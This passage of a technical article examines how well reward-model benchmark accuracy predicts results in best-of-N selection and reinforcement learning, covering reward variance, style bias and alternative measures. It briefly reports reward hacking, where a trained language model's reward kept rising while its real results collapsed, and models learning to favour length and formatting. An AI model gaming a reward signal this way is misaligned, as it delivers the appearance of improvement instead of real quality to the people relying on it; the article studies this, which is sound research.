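where $r_i$ is a response's reward, $g_i$ is its true quality and the bars are averages. The sum is 14 when training uses the true quality itself, and 8, 11 and 1.4 for the three models. Model 3 has the order completely right, but its rewards are so close together that training barely moves. Multiplying them by 10 would fix this, so the spread of two models' rewards is comparable only on a common scale.

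### Results after best-of-N selection

The best evidence for accuracy comes from selection. Malik and colleagues had a language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and following instructions. They then used 113 preference models to pick a response each time. A preference model's score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result of its picks. (RewardBench 2 mostly measures best-of-four accuracy, so guessing scores about 25%.)

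The correlation is this high partly because of the language model used and the wide range of quality among the 113 models. The researchers deliberately chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got so many of the 16 responses right that the preference model's pick mattered less. Among eight similar models whose individual results the paper lists, with scores from 55.6 to 68.7, the correlation works out at only about 0.35. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but comparing them is closer to what a developer does when choosing between models with 72% and 73% accuracy.

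Zhou and colleagues ran a comparable check on their RMB benchmark. They had preference models pick the best of five responses on outside tests of general ability, helpfulness and safety, then compared the models' ranking on this task with their ranking on RMB. The correlations were positive, and RMB's lists of one winner and several losers generally predicted the results better than its pairs did. The older RewardBench predicted them poorly. However, the leaderboard has only eight models of the kind they tested, and with eight models even a rank correlation of 0.5 could easily be due to chance.

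RMB also contains a real case of the Model 1 problem. On helpfulness, Gemini 1.5 Pro ordered 76.3% of pairs correctly, slightly more than the 75.3% for Skywork's 70-billion-parameter critic, but it found the winner in 53.6% of the lists, compared with 64.0% for the critic.

*RM-Bench* (2024) reports that preference models with higher benchmark scores gave larger gains from best-of-N sampling on code and maths. There is also a theoretical reason to expect a link. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a preference model with perfect accuracy is always optimal for best-of-N sampling.

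### Results after reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues also trained the same language model by reinforcement learning against 17 different preference models, using a common algorithm called PPO. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. These are five of the 17 runs:

| Preference model | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench (pairs) | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
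|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, mixed data | 72.9 | 88.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu base, Skywork data only | 66.7 | 88.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu base, mixed data | 67.9 | 85.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu base, three epochs at a high learning rate | 49.8 | 77.0 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu base, flipped labels | 6.1 | 21.9 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

(The last two columns average different tests, so they aren't comparable with each other.)

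The first model was the best of the 17 at selecting responses but almost useless for training. The fourth looks badly overtrained on both benchmarks, yet it trained the language model about as well as the third. Nine of the preference models shared the language model's lineage, had seen similar prompts and scored at least 49.8 on RewardBench 2. The runs using these nine all ended between 59.5 and 60.7, and the correlation between benchmark score and final result works out at −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero. For each run, the researchers reported the best checkpoint from several settings, which probably narrowed the differences and would hide any decline late in training.

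Malik and colleagues conclude that a preference model for reinforcement learning should come from the same lineage as the language model it trains. This conclusion rests on three Llama-based models and one language model. In a separate test, they found that preference models slightly favour text from their own base model, which may be one reason. Mismatched prompts also make results worse, as the second row shows.

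Other experiments also show that a benchmark score can fail to measure what matters in training. *R-Align* (2026) compares two preference models that write out their reasoning and have similar benchmark accuracy. Each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The language model kept improving in one run, but in the other its results collapsed even though the reward rose steadily in both, a failure known as reward hacking. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a milder case, in which training with a 7-billion-parameter preference model made the language model's outputs longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable.

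Pairwise accuracy predicts results in use much better when the test closely matches the task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports 17 reinforcement learning runs with different preference models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while accuracy on CARE, which was closer to the tasks, explained more than 60%.

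### Reward variance

The slow progress under Model 3 is a case of low reward variance. For a prompt $x$ and a language model $\pi$, this is

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r(x))^2\big],$$

the average squared distance between a response's reward and the prompt's mean reward, over responses that $\pi$ itself writes. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum ten times longer, however accurate the preference model is. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small updates, so they also tested the idea on real models.

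The researchers treated an existing preference model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and relabelled UltraFeedback with it. They then trained five preference models on different mixtures of response pairs from UltraFeedback and from Pythia 2.8B, the language model they would later train. A sixth, artificial model kept the true order of all responses but reduced the differences between their rewards. The researchers put the rewards from all six models on the same scale before comparing them.

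| Share of prompts with Pythia's own responses | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| artificial model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one epoch of reinforcement learning, reward variance correlated with the gain in true reward at 0.83. Accuracy correlated negatively with that gain, at −0.51 when measured on UltraFeedback's responses and −0.28 when measured on Pythia's own. The artificial model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on some imperfect preference models worked better than training on the true reward, whose variance was only 0.256.

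The negative correlations should be read cautiously because there were only six models, one of which was built to be accurate but ineffective. Among the five ordinary models, variance and accuracy on Pythia's responses give the same ranking. Only the artificial model separates the two, so the experiment gives no reason to distrust accuracy measured on the responses that training would score, but it gives a strong reason to distrust a plateau measured on other responses. From the third row to the fifth, accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses stays near 76%, while accuracy on Pythia's responses falls by more than 5 points.

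High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public preference models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's reward the most, but it raised the true reward less than training on others did because the model was too inaccurate. The best preference model also differed from one language model to another. Accuracy matters more as training goes on, because a language model trained on an imperfect reward stops improving sooner and can then get worse.

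### Are moderately accurate models better?

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that moderately accurate preference models train better language models than highly accurate ones. The researchers trained three sizes of T5, an older language model, to give long answers to factual questions. They used separate preference models to score relevance, factuality and completeness, and varied each preference model's accuracy by stopping its training after different numbers of steps. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. The best language models were trained with preference models whose accuracy was somewhere in the middle of each range.

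The evidence that moderately accurate preference models give better results is weak. Three other preference models judged the results, and their own accuracies were 70%, 78% and 71%, about the same as the most accurate models under test. A small advantage for a moderately accurate model could therefore be a judging error. Accuracy also rose with the number of training steps, so the effects of accuracy and training length are hard to separate. The proposed explanation also changes between tasks. The preference model that gave the best results produced more variable rewards than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality. This evidence doesn't justify stopping training early to keep accuracy down.

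### When hard cases improve and the average doesn't

A model's average accuracy can also stay the same while what it has learned changes a lot. RM-Bench can show this because it includes every response in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. The correct response has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, the styles match in Normal pairs, and the wrong response has the more elaborate style in Hard pairs. A model that relies on length and formatting does well on Easy pairs and badly on Hard ones.

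Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, used these splits to remove style bias from a 9-billion-parameter preference model without collecting new data. They made many small random changes to the trained model's parameters, keeping them close to their original values, and checked whether the loss on each training pair rose and fell with the loss on Hard pairs. If it did, giving that pair more weight should improve performance on Hard pairs. They combined these measurements into one weight per training pair, to try to raise the loss on Easy pairs and lower it on Hard ones, and retrained the model. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected responses.

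| RM-Bench accuracy | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | −14.0 |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | −1.5 |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | +14.2 |
| Average | 66.9% | 66.4% | −0.4 |

These are means over five seeds, and the standard error of the Hard gain is 1.2 points. Reweighting shrank the gap between Easy and Hard pairs from 45 points to 17, but a developer watching only the average would have concluded that it did nothing. On Hard chat questions, accuracy rose from 30%, far below chance, to 66%.

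Part of this trade-off was deliberate, since the researchers asked for worse performance on Easy pairs. As a side effect, accuracy on Easy pairs fell from 96% to 52% for safe questions that a model should answer. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which annotators had preferred a long answer to a short refusal. Reweighting had given these pairs less weight, apparently because it treated them as examples of a preference for length. Restoring their normal weight reversed about two thirds of the drop without reducing the gain on Hard pairs.

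A second version set separate targets for each subject. It gained 10.2 points on Hard pairs and 1.7 on the average, but lost 4.3 on RewardBench 2, where the first version lost 1.4. The weights also worked on smaller and larger models from the same family but helped a Llama model only slightly. Computing the weights took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

The researchers tuned the method on RM-Bench and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings, so neither score is a fully independent test. The scores also don't show that a language model trained on the new rewards would write better answers. There is good reason to expect some benefit, though, because a language model in reinforcement learning can add length and headings to any answer, and it will learn to do so if the preference model favors them, even if few test pairs reveal that bias.

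### What to measure once accuracy has stalled

Accuracy is still worth measuring first. Malik and colleagues report that running RewardBench 2 on an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 8 minutes, far less than a reinforcement learning run. The benchmark also detects severe failures, such as the preference model trained on flipped labels, which lowered the language model's average score from 54.1 to 38.0. Razin and colleagues add that more accurate preference models are usually harder to exploit and tend to reach a given true reward with less drift from the starting model.

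Once accuracy has passed that check and stopped rising, these measures are more informative than another decimal place:

| Measure | New labels needed | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-four accuracy | none, with full rankings | selecting responses |
| Accuracy on the language model's own responses | yes | reinforcement learning |
| Reward variance on those responses | none | reinforcement learning |
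| Accuracy when the better response is the plainer one | none | finding a style bias |
| Reward spread among equally good answers | a few prompts with several right answers | reinforcement learning |

For the second measure, the developer in the running example could sample two responses to each of 500 prompts from the language model they plan to train and have annotators compare them. This would measure accuracy to within about 4 points. The same responses can give a first estimate of reward variance, though more responses per prompt would make it steadier. To compare two preference models, the developer should first divide each model's rewards by their standard deviation on a shared set of responses.

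The last row comes from a part of RewardBench 2 with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good preference model scores every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the differences among the right ones. Otherwise, reinforcement learning may push the language model towards always saying "red". Kaufmann and colleagues propose a broader measure, the correlation between the sizes of the predicted and true reward gaps, but real datasets seldom contain the true gaps.

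*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong rankings do no harm in reinforcement learning and a few even help. It proposes versions of accuracy that weight each error by the harm it does. These measures usually predicted the trained language model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

The most reliable way to test whether a new preference model gives better results is a small trial of its intended use. If the model will be used to select responses, annotators can compare the ones picked by the old and new models. If it will be used for reinforcement learning, the developer can do a short run with each preference model and have annotators compare the two resulting language models' answers at several checkpoints, since an early gain can later reverse. A trial with 500 prompts can detect a clear improvement but not a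 slight one.
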